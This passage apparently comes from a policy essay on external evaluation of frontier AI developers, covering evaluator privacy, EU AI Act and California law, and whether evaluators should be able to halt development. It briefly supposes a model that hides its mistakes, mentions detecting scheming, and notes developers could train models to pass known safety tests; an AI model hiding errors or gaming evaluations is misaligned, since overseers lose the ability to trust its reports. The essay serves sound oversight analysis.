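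Evaluators may also need to keep secrets from the company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need privacy and considers cryptographic and hardware-based ways to provide it. If a developer learned the exact questions in a safety test, it could train its model to pass them without making it safer in other situations. Evaluators who work on company devices would find it hard to keep their questions secret.

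In one version of Apollo's proposal for confidential data inspection, the evaluator sends instructions for a grading model, and the developer runs them on its training data and returns only the scores. This protects the data, but the evaluator relies on the developer to run the right instructions on the right files. Replay in a jointly secured cluster, as Baker and colleagues describe, could check this without giving the evaluator the data.

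Apollo Research excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation under review. But an evaluator can still depend on a company's goodwill for its next round of access. The letter's conditions on funding and retaliation address that problem, though a company could decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason.

### What should happen after a bad finding

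Suppose METR found that OpenAI's largest training run had produced a model that hides its mistakes. One option is for METR to publish the finding and let OpenAI decide what to do. The public, investors, customers and the company's board could then put pressure on OpenAI. The embedded arrangements appear to work this way so far, and this places little burden on a company. Apollo notes that testing a final checkpoint delays the release for as long as the tests take, whereas evaluators can study a training run while it is under way. Apollo even suggests separating these assessments from release schedules at first, because most of the early value lies in learning how to do them, but a finding could then arrive after the release.

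A stricter rule would require a favourable finding before a company may continue. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulation should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests. These include that the developer has thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks are good proxies for the real danger, and that testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The paper also argues that development should halt if the tests show unacceptable danger or if the developer can't justify the assumptions.

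Under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, a company would have to stop while a question remains open, whereas it may go ahead if evaluators only publish. They also write that many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, so the rule, applied strictly, could halt much of today's most advanced development. Supporters would say this accurately reflects how little the tests establish. Critics could reply that no complex technology would meet such a standard at the start.

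A third option is to let evaluators find the facts and leave any decision to stop to a public authority, which would need the legal power and staff to act.

### What the law already allows

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include the language models behind most AI agents, since August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and can request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

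These powers concern the European market. They don't clearly let the Commission halt a training run or stop a company from using an unreleased model internally, although Apollo expects some of the most severe risks at that stage. An embedded evaluator may therefore see a danger before the Commission can act on it.

Article 14 of the Act also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stop it safely, with a stop button or a similar procedure. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rule can't ensure that overseers recognise a danger. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, most testers approved a dangerous command.

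California relies more on disclosure. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. The attorney general can seek fines, but the Act doesn't require a licence before a model's release. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can bring out evidence that a company would prefer to keep private, but this one came months after the attack.

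Under some proposals, a government would license private organisations to check developers against publicly set goals. Under SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, a developer that passed would gain some protection in lawsuits. Certification would be voluntary, but this protection would give developers a financial reason to seek it. Verifiers competing for clients would have a reason to be lenient, so the scheme would depend on the government's willingness to revoke their licences.

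### Joining or separating the power to check and the power to stop

The main argument for letting evaluators intervene as well as check is that companies may ignore their findings. But evaluators may learn less if every finding can stop a project, because employees might speak less freely and lawyers might restrict access. This is the main argument against combining the two powers.

Suppose an evaluator that can only publish finds 80% of serious problems and the company acts on 60% of those, so 48% are prevented. Suppose another evaluator, with the power to stop the company, finds only 65% because people are more guarded with it, but can act on everything it finds, so 65% are prevented. The first arrangement would be better only if the company acted on more than 81% of published findings. These numbers are invented. A real comparison would need evidence of how often companies act on findings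 and how much information they would withhold from an evaluator that could stop them. OpenAI says it fixed the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found, which would be an encouraging example if someone verified the fixes.

The consequences of mistakes also differ, because a company can publicly answer a mistaken report, but a mistaken halt can set its work back by weeks. If five of 100 models are dangerous, an evaluator that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones would stop four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones. That may be worthwhile if the dangerous ones could do great harm. But the evaluator would need a way to correct its errors quickly, such as an appeal to a second body. Apollo, for one, considers the methods for detecting scheming unsettled.

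Conflicts of interest also become more serious. A company that chooses its own evaluators has some reason to prefer lenient ones, and more reason if their approval decides whether it can release a product. A strict evaluator could therefore lose its access. But if an approved model causes harm, the victims may sue the evaluator, and that risk could make evaluators refuse approval whenever they are in doubt.

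A public authority is less exposed to these pressures because the law, rather than the company, gives it access. It can still fail. The FAA could withhold approval from the Boeing 737 MAX, but it lacked an accurate understanding of MCAS, so that power was of little use. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate US agency, investigates aviation accidents and publishes recommendations but can't ground aircraft.

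The EU's AI Act already contains a similar division for general-purpose models. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects a serious risk, and the Commission then decides whether to investigate or act. Embedded evaluators could be given a similar right to send urgent findings to an authority without the company's approval. The authority could impose a short pause while it examined the evidence, so a mistaken alert would delay a project by days instead of ending it. This would require changes to the confidentiality terms and, for models still in training, new legal powers.
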